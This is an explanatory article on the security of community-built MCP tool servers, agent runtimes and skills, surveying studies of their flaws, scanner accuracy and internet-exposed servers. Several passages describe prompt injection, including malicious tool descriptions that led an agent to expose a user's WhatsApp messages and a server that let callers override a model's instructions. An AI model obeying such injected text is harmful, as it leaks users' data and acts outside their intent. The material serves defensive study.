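# Security of community-built plugins, tool servers and wrappers for AI agents

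## How community-built tools give an agent access to a computer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each step. The model only takes in and produces text, so opening a file, running a command or sending an email requires other software to turn its output into operations on a machine or account. Large companies write some of that software, and hobbyists, volunteers and small teams write much of the rest and publish it on code-sharing sites such as GitHub.

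Community-built software for agents comes in three kinds. An agent runtime, or wrapper, is the program around the model that builds prompts, runs tool calls and checks permissions. A tool server is a separate program that gives the agent tools, such as ones for reading files or searching a database. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular type of task.

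Runtimes and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, whereas connecting ten applications to twenty tools without a standard could require 200 separate connectors.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user keeps invoices in a folder and asks an agent on the same laptop which ones are unpaid. The runtime has already connected to a tool server for files. The runtime, which the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the "host", creates one small connecting component, a "client", for each server. The client requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The runtime merges the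 entries from all connected servers into one catalogue for the model.

Next the runtime builds a prompt from the user's question, the tool descriptions and any stored memory or documents that seem relevant. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. In this example, the tool lists the files in a folder, and the argument is the folder's path. The runtime parses the reply, checks whether the call is allowed and, if so, passes it to the server. The server opens the folder and returns the file names as text, which the runtime adds to the conversation. The model then calls a tool to read the first invoice, and the loop repeats until the model has enough information to answer.

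The tool server accesses the disk, normally with the user's own privileges, so it can open anything the user can, including saved passwords and keys. It is restricted to a particular folder, such as one for invoices, only if its author wrote a check to enforce this or someone put the server in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what a program can access.

A person may not see any of this happen. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, states that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call and that servers "must" validate their inputs and control access. In such documents, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation, but a program can ignore either. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes the project's own admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles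 at the protocol level".

### Who writes the software, and how people install it

Runtimes such as OpenClaw (a hobby project), Nanobot and PicoClaw are finished programs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with programming libraries, where a developer builds the surrounding application and decides what it may do. A runtime skips that step. It already contains the planning loop and the connections to the shell (the program that carries out typed commands), the files, the browser and the messaging accounts, and it runs with the full privileges of whoever starts it.

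Tool servers are small by design, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture* (2026) lists as a principle that they "should be extremely easy to build". Anyone can publish one. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports more than ten thousand public servers, spread over GitHub and directories such as MCP.so, Glama, PulseMCP and Smithery. Some are published by individuals, and others by companies such as Slack for their own products. In one dataset of MCP repositories, described in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the median project had four active contributors.

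Maintenance varies widely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 40.9% of servers had received an update in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. Small, new servers are not necessarily worse than other open-source software, though. A study of 1,899 open-source servers, which *A Two-Dimensional Study* also summarizes, found more development activity than in traditional open-source projects and similar maintainability problems.

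A user typically installs a local tool server by downloading it from its source repository or by adding an entry to the runtime's configuration that tells the runtime how to start it. In its *Research Briefing*, the security firm Wiz equates this step with running arbitrary code on one's own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires runtimes with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and wait for approval before running it.

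Skills are even simpler to write. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Folders for scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only as needed. If the instructions call for a bundled script, the agent runs it, and the model sees the output without ever reading the code.

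People install skills by copying the folder into place, sharing it through version control, or downloading it from a public registry such as ClawHub. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills*, the launch note for the format, advises users to keep to trusted sources because a skill lets the model execute code.

Tool servers and skills have much looser controls than the system they replaced. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024. A plugin's code ran on its provider's machines, not the user's, it could perform only the operations it had declared, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Neither MCP nor the major skill marketplaces require a review. A skill's author may list the tools the skill needs, but the format does not require runtimes to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,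 applies it, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. A user approves a skill once, and the approval carries over to later sessions and to later versions of the skill's text.

### Child process or web service

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways for a runtime and a tool server to exchange messages. The choice between them largely determines who else can reach the server.

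In the first method, called stdio, the runtime starts the server as a child process on the same machine, and the two exchange text through the operating system's standard input and output. The server opens no network port, so strangers on the network can't connect to it, and usually only the runtime that launched it calls it. However, stdio doesn't limit the server's access to the user's files, and text from strangers can still reach the server through the model.

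With the second, Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent web service that can answer many clients. It may run in a company's data centre or on the user's laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) sets out three protections:

- The server must check the origin of incoming connections, that is, which website a browser request comes from. Otherwise a web page that the user happens to visit may be able to send requests to a server on the user's own machine, an attack known as DNS rebinding.
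- A server that runs locally should listen only on "localhost", the address by which a computer reaches itself, and not on all of the machine's network connections.
- The server should authenticate every connection, which means making callers prove who they are.

The last two are recommendations, and the NSA observes that many implementations omit authentication entirely. An insecure default is a setting that leaves users exposed until they change it, such as one that makes a server listen on every network connection without requiring a login.

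### Why ordinary faults do more damage here

The faults that recur in this software are old ones, and programmers have known the remedies for decades.

| Fault | Cause | Effect | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The program pastes input into the text of a database query | A caller reads or changes records outside the intended query | Send the query and the values separately |
| Command injection | The program pastes input into a line that the shell interprets | A caller runs commands of their own | Start the intended program directly, with its arguments kept apart |
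| Path traversal | The program does not check where a file path really leads | A caller reads or writes outside the permitted folder | Work out the full path first, then compare it with the folder |
| Missing authentication | The program answers anyone who connects | A stranger uses every tool on offer | Require a login or token |

The first three may never matter in a small program for private use, because only the owner types the input. That changes when a model supplies the arguments. The model composes them from everything in its prompt, and much of the prompt may come from outsiders through web pages, emails, shared documents and the results of earlier tool calls. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model follows as if the user had written it. For example, an invoice from a stranger could contain an instruction to the agent, and the agent's next tool call might carry it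 out.

No complete fix exists within the model itself. Li and colleagues explain why by comparing the problem to the database fault in the first row. A parameterized query keeps the command and the values in separate channels, so the database cannot execute a value as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data as one run of text, with no comparable separation. The problem is worse in a skill because the whole file consists of instructions.

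The other half of the explanation is that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every stage of a runtime executes with the same privileges as the whole, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in one stage. Safeguards in one stage don't make up for mistakes in another. A sandbox doesn't help if the runtime resolves a tool's path outside it, and a permission check comes too late if the skill's setup code has already run.

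Combining tools adds risk. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) treats risk as a property of the session, because users routinely connect several servers at once. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The model reads tool descriptions like any other text, and the malicious server's descriptions induced the agent to expose the user's messages without exploiting any flaw in the WhatsApp server.

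According to the same blog post, however, a single injected instruction can already make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, even without a tool server. Command injection in a tool server therefore adds little danger for a user whose agent can already run any command. It matters most to someone who has deliberately given the agent only a narrow tool, or whose server accepts connections from other people.

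### Flaw, malice and exposure

Headlines about "vulnerable" agent tools tend to merge three problems with different remedies: flaws, malicious packages and exposure. A flaw is a mistake by a well-meaning author, such as a missing path check. The author fixes it and users update. A malicious package is harmful by design, so updating doesn't help, and the user has to remove it and replace any passwords or keys it could have read. Exposure means that someone has made a program reachable by strangers, whether or not it has a bug. The NSA gives the example of a trivial weather server that its owner deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to handle sensitive data. The person who runs the server can fix this by closing the port or adding a login.

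These categories sometimes overlap. A tool's author chooses its default settings, and an insecure default leaves the user's machine exposed. A supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through software they already trust and install, turns a sound package into a malicious one from one version to the next.

Some counts deliberately combine malicious and careless code. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, scanned the 31,132 that remained after filtering, and reported that 26.1% contained at least one vulnerability. Their definition covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as relying on another package without specifying a version, because their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, but Liu and colleagues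 say this figure includes legitimate functions of such tools as well as real vulnerabilities. Only 5.2% of all scanned skills showed patterns in the highest of three severity tiers. That tier also covers code that creates an immediate risk without any sign of malicious intent, so the 5.2% is not a count of malware.

### Advisories, severity and the accuracy of scanners

The usual public record of a flaw in a particular program is an advisory, which names the software, the affected versions and the fix. Many advisories also receive a CVE number, which lets different databases refer to the same flaw. CVE-2025-49596, for example, concerns MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers during development. According to the NSA, the program accepted unverified input, which allowed an attacker to run code remotely, and version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers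 types of flaw instead of single cases, so command injection into an operating system is always CWE-78.

Most advisories carry a severity rating, commonly a CVSS score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow. It doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and it doesn't account for how a given user has set up the program. Research papers often use their own scales. Liu and colleagues assign tiers from a fixed table of code patterns, so their "high" is not equivalent to a CVSS "high". A large number of advisories is also ambiguous, because it depends on how many people are looking for flaws as well as how many flaws there are.

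Advisories cover confirmed flaws, but counts across thousands of projects usually come from scanners. Many scanners rely on static analysis, which searches source code for flaws without running it. A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. If 50 of 1,000 tool servers have a real flaw, and a scanner raises alarms on 100 servers and is right about 40, its precision is 40% (40 of 100) and its recall is 80% (40 of 50). Counting alarms would suggest that 10% of the servers are vulnerable, when the true figure is 5%.

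Multiplying the number of alarms by the precision and dividing by the recall corrects the count. In the example, 100 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Liu and colleagues measured 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall against hand-labelled skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, their 26.1% would become about 27.4%. But the hand labels follow the same broad definition of a vulnerability, so good precision here does not mean that the scanner found flaws in the narrow sense.

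Zhang and colleagues wrote static-analysis rules for agent runtimes and tested them on 217 held-out OpenClaw advisories. Recall rose from 21.7% under the standard rules to 66.8% with one analysis engine, and from 13.8% to 75.1% with another. But precision was low when they ran the rules on live code, and people had to sort through the alarms by hand.

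## How many tool servers have real flaws: the sweep of 19,000 repositories

*Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser, 2026) reports on a search of more than 19,000 open-source tool-server repositories on GitHub, in which language models did most of the reading. Few surveys of tool servers check their alarms by hand, and those that do usually check a small sample. Oliveira and Fiser published figures for every step of their checking, which show how many of the initial alarms remained after it. Both work for TrendAI, a security company that sells protection for AI systems.

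### From 17,558 alarms to 93 flaws

An agent built on Google's Gemini model first scanned the source code and flagged 17,558 flaws. Oliveira and Fiser read several randomly chosen reports and found that the agent treated every potential issue as a vulnerability, although the prompt had told it not to. They then prompted the same model to assess its findings critically and remove anything unproven. It kept just over 15,000, discarding less than 15%.

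For the next pass, they switched to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it 2,287 of the remaining candidates, drawn at random, and it kept 438. They then reviewed all 438 by hand and judged 93 exploitable, about 4.1% of the sample. The agent's precision was therefore 21.2% (95% confidence interval 18% to 25%).

SQL injection made up 26% of the 93, remote code execution 22.5% and path traversal 19%. Remote code execution, which lets a caller run their own code on the server's machine, often came from command injection in a tool that wraps a well-known command-line program. Another 7.5% were authentication bypasses, where the server had a login that its author had built incorrectly. Oliveira and Fiser recommend barriers outside the program, such as a container that hides the rest of the disk, firewall rules, and a separate login system that gives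 each user only the permissions they need. These limit the damage a flaw can do until the author fixes the code.

Manual review eliminated 345 of the 438 candidates. Oliveira and Fiser label the largest group, 56.4% of the 438, "context-irrelevant", meaning that the agent flagged suspicious lines without considering the program around them. Sometimes it reported an SQL injection that allowed writing to a database when the server already offered writing as a normal function. It also reported flaws in stdio servers, where anyone who can send the server messages directly already has some access to the machine. Another 17% of the candidates were reports of a missing login, which the agent had been instructed to ignore because most tool servers have none. The other rejected candidates, 5.3% of the 438, were flaws that attackers were very unlikely to exploit.

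The decision about stdio servers is debatable, because prompt injection can still reach them through the model. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of the flaws they set aside could still matter, for example if an attacker redirected the runtime's requests to a malicious model. Remote-code-execution flaws made up 17% of the context-irrelevant group, or about 42 cases. Counting all of them would raise the total from 93 to 135, or 5.9% of the sample.

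### What the sample implies for all 19,000

Oliveira and Fiser estimate the total by multiplying 4.1% by the 19,000 repositories, which gives about 770. But the 4.1% is a share of candidate flaws, not of repositories, so the product has no clear unit. They treat it both as a number of exploitable vulnerabilities and as roughly 4% of repositories.

The sample came from the pool of just over 15,000 candidates, so the share applies to that pool:

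15,000 × 93 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 610 flaws

That is about a fifth lower than the published estimate, and it still counts flaws rather than repositories. The 93 confirmed flaws were in only 68 repositories. Scaling up the 68 in the same way gives about 446 repositories, or 2.3% of the 19,000.

Even the estimate of 446 affected repositories is an upper limit. A repository with five real flaws among the candidates has five chances of entering the sample, so scaling up the sample overstates the number of such repositories. If every affected repository had exactly five, about 120 repositories would account for all 610 flaws, and a random draw of 2,287 candidates would be expected to include flaws from about 68 of those repositories, as the actual draw did. The sample is therefore compatible with roughly 120 to 446 affected repositories, or 0.6% to 2.3%, before allowing for chance.

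Counting missed flaws would raise the estimate. Nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the Claude agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser assume that its recall was between 60% and 100%, which is the main reason their published range runs from 600 to 1,650. At 60% recall, the 610 flaws would become about 1,020. The ceiling of 446 repositories would rise to about 740, or 3.9%, if the missed flaws were spread across repositories in the same way as the known ones. Neither calculation includes flaws that the Gemini agent never flagged or wrongly dropped in its second pass. The true share of vulnerable repositories could well be 4%, but the sample doesn't establish that.

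### Signs of AI-written code

Oliveira and Fiser also looked for AI-written code in the repositories. They first searched GitHub's contributor records for AI bots such as GitHub Copilot and found activity in 8.3% of the repositories. This method misses AI-written code committed under a developer's own name, so they also searched the source files for traits they associate with models, including emoji, decorative boxes, heavy commenting and excessive error handling. They estimate from these traits that at least 20% of the repositories contain AI-written code.

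Of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws, 29 (42.6%) showed traits of AI-written code. Oliveira and Fiser conclude that AI-written code is overrepresented among vulnerable servers. Testing that conclusion requires comparing the 42.6% with the share of all 19,000 repositories that the same test would flag at the same thresholds.

The 20% is a judgement based on several traits that occur at very different rates, so it is not that base rate. Of all the repositories, 8.3% had more than ten error-handling blocks in one file, about 19% had more than five, 23.6% had decorative boxes and 50.3% had unused imports. Oliveira and Fiser don't say which combination of traits put a repository among the 42.6%. If any one trait was enough, the base rate would be at least 50.3%, and vulnerable repositories would show signs of AI less often than average. The contributor records, where both percentages come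 from the same method, point in that direction. AI bots appear in 3% of the vulnerable repositories and 8.3% of all repositories, although the 3% is only two repositories.

If the properly measured base rate were 20%, the association would be real, but it would not show that AI tools caused the flaws. A large project has more files in which one of these traits can appear and more places for a flaw. Some traits also have other origins. For example, the file with the most defensive code, 14,764 blocks, came from converting a web interface into a tool server. A fair test would compare repositories of similar size, age, language and purpose, and then establish whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines.

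### Scanners that flag almost every server

Most large surveys cover only source code, because getting thousands of programs to run is laborious. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, automated that work with a team of AI agents that build each server, diagnose failures and repair them. The researchers then tested the servers by exchanging real protocol messages with them. Their collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 different servers, of which more than 37,288 run well enough to study in operation.

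Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. *After the Party* (2026) reports the same problem with skills, where three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings in the ClawHub registry.

Chen and colleagues measured precision per alert, but a server needs only one correct alert to have a real problem, so we can't halve the 96.89% to conclude that about 48% of servers are vulnerable. If each alert had an independent 50% chance of being right, a server with one alert would have a 50% chance of a real problem, and a server with five would have a 97% chance. In practice the errors are not independent. A badly written rule misfires on every server with the same harmless feature, so a single rule can produce thousands of false alerts.

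A small audit shows how this happens. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran a Cisco pattern-matching scanner on 33 local servers and reviewed all 27 of its alerts. The scanner compares tool descriptions with phrases typical of attacks. Eight alerts were for prompt injection, but the descriptions all merely told the model to call one tool before another, which is ordinary documentation. Ten more alerts concerned functions the tools exist to provide, such as taking screenshots in a browser tool. One of these descriptions mentioned script tags only to explain that the tool removes them. Three alerts were plain mistakes.

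Cankurt counts the other six as genuine concerns, which gives a precision of 22%. Even some of these are capabilities the developer intended, such as running arbitrary SQL in a database administration tool. Whether such a tool is dangerous depends on who can call it and which database it can reach, and its description includes neither fact.

A high rate can also come from counting weaknesses instead of exploitable flaws. A weakness is a condition that could make a program vulnerable in the right circumstances. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses in 222 Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars and found at least one in 191 of them (86.0%). There were 15,962 findings in total, or about 84 per affected repository. The most common types were missing authorization (30.4%), exposure of sensitive information (15.9%) and missing authentication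 (15.3%). SQL injection made up 6.7%.

Kumar and colleagues relied mainly on two static-analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 54 search queries for Joern, then refined the queries until they ran without errors and behaved consistently across repositories. This process didn't measure how many of the matches were real flaws. Missing authorization alone appeared in 154 repositories, but a stdio server usually needs no login, and Oliveira and Fiser did not count a missing login there as a flaw.

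Kumar and colleagues also rate most of the 222 repositories as high or very high risk. They set the riskiest repository in the sample to 100 and the least risky to 0, so the ratings only show how risky each repository is relative to the others.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a follow-up to the sweep, shows how much the share of flawed servers depends on whether a missing login counts as a flaw. It matched the sweep's findings with directory data on 9,695 servers. Of these, 5,832 (60%) had some security issue, but for 3,573 the only issue was a missing login. Excluding those leaves 2,259 servers (23%) with what TrendAI calls "confirmed" issues.

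The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which manual review rejected nearly four in five of the candidates that had passed three rounds of screening by models. TrendAI describes no comparable review of the 2,259 servers, so the figure is best read as a count of unconfirmed alarms. The same limitation applies to the follow-up's main conclusion, that servers with more stars, more development activity or a directory's "verified" badge had about as many issues on average as the rest. This finding is a reason not to treat a badge as proof of safety, but it is based on alarms, and scanners may be more accurate for some groups of servers than for others.

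### Why published rates run from under 1% to 97%

Surveys that count only confirmed flaws give the lowest figures. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) searched 15,452 repositories with a static-analysis tool, MCP-BiFlow. MCP-BiFlow traces an agent tool's arguments to dangerous operations such as shell commands, and outside content into the results that the model reads. The search produced 549 groups of alarms. A first review marked 278 groups as worth reporting, and a second, stricter review confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers. Most of the rejected alarms concerned input that could not influence the flagged operation.

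Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 repositories and used a different standard of proof, counting a flaw only when they could trigger it in a running server through an agent. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have received CVE numbers. They searched only for command injection, path traversal and requests to addresses the server should not contact, and they excluded tools whose purpose is to run any command.

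The reported rate of flaws can depend as much on the denominator as on the standard of proof. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogues 21,097 servers from nine registries, but static analysis returned results for only 4,292 of them and flagged 2,818. The flagged servers are 13.4% of the catalogue and 65.7% of those analysed. The lower figure counts servers that nobody analysed as clean. Applying the higher figure to the whole catalogue assumes that the analysed servers resemble the rest, although the selection left out remote services and servers whose code was unavailable.

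| Study | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | At most 0.3% | Repositories with a flaw that the team triggered in a running server | 39,884 repositories |
| Hou and colleagues | 0.6% | Servers with a flaw confirmed by strict manual review | 15,452 repositories |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 4% as published; up to 2.3% with the corrected denominator | Repositories with a manually confirmed flaw, projected from a sample | About 19,000 repositories |
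| *My Credentials, Please* | 13.4% or 65.7% | Servers with a static-analysis alarm | 21,097 catalogued or 4,292 analysed |
| TrendAI | 23% or 60% | Servers with a reported issue, excluding or including those that only lack a login | 9,695 servers in directories |
| Kumar and colleagues | 86.0% | Repositories with at least one weakness | 222 popular Python repositories |
| Chen and colleagues | 96.89% | Servers that existing scanners call risky | Servers in MCPZoo |

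People also repeat percentages with the wrong denominator. Cankurt says a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 servers and found "tool poisoning", or hidden instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5% of them. *AgentBound* (2025) points out that Hasan and colleagues ran the relevant scanner on only 73 servers. The 5.5% therefore represents about four servers.

The lowest rates are probably too low, because scanners miss many flaws. Hou and colleagues tested five scanners on 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP software. CodeQL found 1, Semgrep 8, Snyk Code 10, MCPScan 11 and MCP-BiFlow 30. General-purpose scanners can recognize where a conventional web application receives its input, but tool servers register their tools in many different ways, and a scanner can't trace data from an entry point it hasn't found. Sun and colleagues report that two other scanners made for MCP missed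 63.8% and 73.1% of the flaws in their comparison.

CodeQL's result also matters for the 86% rate, because Kumar and colleagues used CodeQL as one of their two main tools. A scanner can raise alarms in most repositories and still miss known flaws. MCP-BiFlow's 94% recall was measured on already publicly reported flaws, and its recall on unreported ones may be lower.

For a user deciding whether to install a particular server, the confirmed rates are more useful than the alarm rates, which mainly measure how much code would need a closer look. Across the surveys with manual or live confirmation, between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred repositories had a demonstrable flaw, and the true rates may be higher.

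### Which flaws reach the public record, and how authors fix them

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched for every CVE record on MCP published between January 2025 and February 2026 and found 119 records. "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare, and 72 of the records had no stated connection to the protocol. After removing duplicates, passing mentions and incomplete entries, they were left with 24 vulnerabilities: 11 in tool servers, 8 in client applications and 5 in software development kits.

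For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the US National Vulnerability Database, which uses the same CVE records. They started with 116 entries as of February 2026 and kept 35, all in open-source tool servers. Two teams working from almost the same records therefore counted 11 and 35 server vulnerabilities, because even for published flaws the count depends on what each team accepts as part of MCP.

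He and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 vulnerabilities in the public record (87.5%) were rated high or critical. One plausible reason is that tool servers often have access to files, databases and accounts. Another is that researchers are more likely to report a serious flaw than a minor one, so the 87.5% doesn't describe flaws in general.

The types of vulnerability also differ from those in the TrendAI sweep. Command injection accounts for 7 of the 24 vulnerabilities, path traversal for 5 and remote code execution for 4. None is an SQL injection, the most common type in the sweep. Shi and colleagues added 18 flaws from public discussions on GitHub, for a total of 53 in 45 servers. Command injection accounts for 27 of the 53 flaws and SQL injection for only 2.

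Part of the difference is probably that people who report flaws tend to study popular tools and flaws that give control of a machine, while the sweep also covered obscure database connectors. The search method matters too. Of the 118 flaws that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 111 involved code execution and 5 involved database queries.

He and colleagues trace 18 of their 24 cases to poor checking of input. Two cases in client software show that the input need not come from a chat:

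- **Orval (CVE-2026-22785).** Orval generates code from a written description of a web service. It copied a text field from that description into the generated code without making it safe, so a malicious description could run code on the developer's machine. Version 7.18.0 sanitizes the field.
- **Dive (CVE-2026-23523).** Dive is a desktop application that manages connections to tool servers. A specially made link could add an attacker's server without adequate confirmation from the user. Version 0.13.0 requires stronger confirmation.

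Fixing such flaws can take more than adding a single check. In the cases Shi and colleagues could examine, the average repair changed 204 lines across more than three files, although a few large rewrites may have raised the average. Of 41 repairs, 19 replaced the unsafe operation with a safer implementation, 17 cleaned the input, three removed the feature, and two isolated the program. Four of the 41 flaws remained exploitable afterwards.

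Markdownify, a tool server that converts web pages to text, received a doubtful fix for CVE-2025-5276. It originally checked only that the caller had supplied an address, so a caller could make it fetch pages from the private network around the server, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. Its maintainer restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private ones. A user then pointed out that the new check had the same known gaps as the software it came from.

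Shi and colleagues propose a stopgap for unrepaired servers. Their system, SpellSmith, adds warnings to the tool descriptions and prompts the model to reconsider each call. In tests with GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 56.61% to 0.04%. Even warnings about the wrong type of flaw reduced the rate to 9.89% without the reconsideration step, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious in general. The flaw remains, and a caller who can reach the server without going through the model can still exploit it.

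Most maintainers in the study responded. They gave 33 of the 53 flaws high priority and fixed another 8 with less urgency. They replied about 9 others without fixing them, and never answered about the remaining 3. Fixes took an average of 37.3 days. The unfixed flaws were still open when Shi and colleagues stopped collecting data, an average of 92.3 days after becoming public.

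## Tool servers left open to the internet

To count the tool servers that strangers can reach, researchers have to search the internet and contact the servers they find. Surveys of source code can't provide this count, because the same program may run privately on one machine and publicly on another. Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, ran such a search in July 2026 for *Exposed by Design*, confirming 640 live servers and testing 414 of them for flaws.

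### Finding and counting live servers

Running tool servers have no central directory and no fixed port number, so Padilla's search program collected possible addresses from eleven sources. These were a public log of website certificates, the code-hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, the tool-server directories Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP, and the search engines Censys, FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines.

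The program sent each address the greeting that opens an MCP session and counted only valid replies. It ran four times between 15 and 24 July and confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, a total of 640 after removing duplicates. A second program then tested 414 of the 640. The rest rejected the test messages, replied in a form the program couldn't use, or had gone offline.

Other searches produced very different totals. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Saleme's *May 2026* (2026) quotes a count of 1,467 from the security company Trend Micro, in an update also dated 28 April. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973.

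| Source | Date | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, quoted by Saleme | July 2025 and April 2026 | 492, then 1,467 | Search for exposed servers |
| Censys | 28 April and 6 May 2026 | 12,520, then over 21,000 | Its own scan of the internet |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | FOFA and Shodan, then a greeting to each address |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Eleven sources, then a greeting to each address |

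Censys began collecting the data only on 24 April and expected the total to grow as its scanners found more servers, so the near-doubling of its count in eight days doesn't mean that the number of servers grew that much. The figures also count services rather than owners, and one owner may run several. In the April data, 42.6% of services offered exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, and a single internet address hosted 177 services.

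The 414 servers Padilla tested are about 2% of the 21,000 that Censys counted. The sample wasn't random, because servers listed in a directory or mentioned on GitHub were more likely to be included than ones nobody had advertised.

### How many servers require a login

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login. OAuth is a standard in which the user approves access on a login page and the connecting program receives a limited token instead of a password. Padilla sometimes calls these 380 servers "unauthenticated", but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. In Padilla's largest run, 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) let anyone call their tools without any credential.

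Padilla's selection of servers also raises the 91.8%, because the search program left out any server that answered the greeting with a login error, as a server with a working login often would.

Zhou and colleagues, whose earlier study Padilla cites, kept such servers in their count. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. When two researchers checked 100 of these by hand, they found one false positive. The results were:

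- 3,233 servers (40.55%) offered their tools without any login.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
- 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or an API key.

In this larger sample, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% in Padilla's. The 40.55% figure is the better estimate of the share of servers open to anyone.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had mistakenly left out the login. The researchers reported the problem, which was assigned CVE-2025-61510.

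Servers that require a login can still have flaws in how it works. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers from start to finish and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaws, present in 96.6% of these servers, concerned the automatic registration of new client programs. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. But the tested servers are only about 5% of the OAuth servers, and the researchers could test them partly because outsiders could complete the login. Another 316 servers had company access controls that kept the researchers out, so the 100% rate may not apply to them.

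### Command tools and confirmed flaws

Across the 640 servers, Padilla's study found 687 tools that offered to run shell commands without access controls. Anyone who can use such a tool can run commands on the server's machine without exploiting a flaw.

The figure of 687 is a count of tools, and one server can offer many. The largest run found 41 servers rated "critical", which Padilla describes as those with unauthenticated shell access. Padilla identified the 687 tools from their names and descriptions, which don't prove that a tool works. Censys says the same about its own data, and adds that some tools may belong to dummy deployments or ask for a token when called.

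Censys also reports the number 687, but for services in a "system control" category, which it defined by matching tool names. The two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Only about 90 of the services in the Censys data had a tool with a plain name such as "run_command".

Padilla's tests also led to 68 advisories for flaws that he had checked by hand. At publication, 19 were public and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to respond. Padilla describes three of the public ones in detail:

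| Server | Class | Cause | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lectorium-corpus-mcp | SQL injection (critical) | The document search put the caller's text directly into a database query | A caller could retrieve records outside the intended search | The maintainer released a patch |
| epwforge | Server-side request forgery (high) | A tool fetched any web address without checking it | A caller could direct requests at the cloud provider's internal service, which can hand out account credentials | The tool now accepts only approved addresses |
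| frootai | Prompt injection (high) | The server inserted the caller's text into the model's standing instructions | A caller could override those instructions | The server now neutralizes the characters that separate sections of the prompt |

The evidence for epwforge is weaker than for the other two. Padilla inferred the flaw from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the internal service, but it doesn't establish that the service replied, because a failed connection can also cause a long wait.

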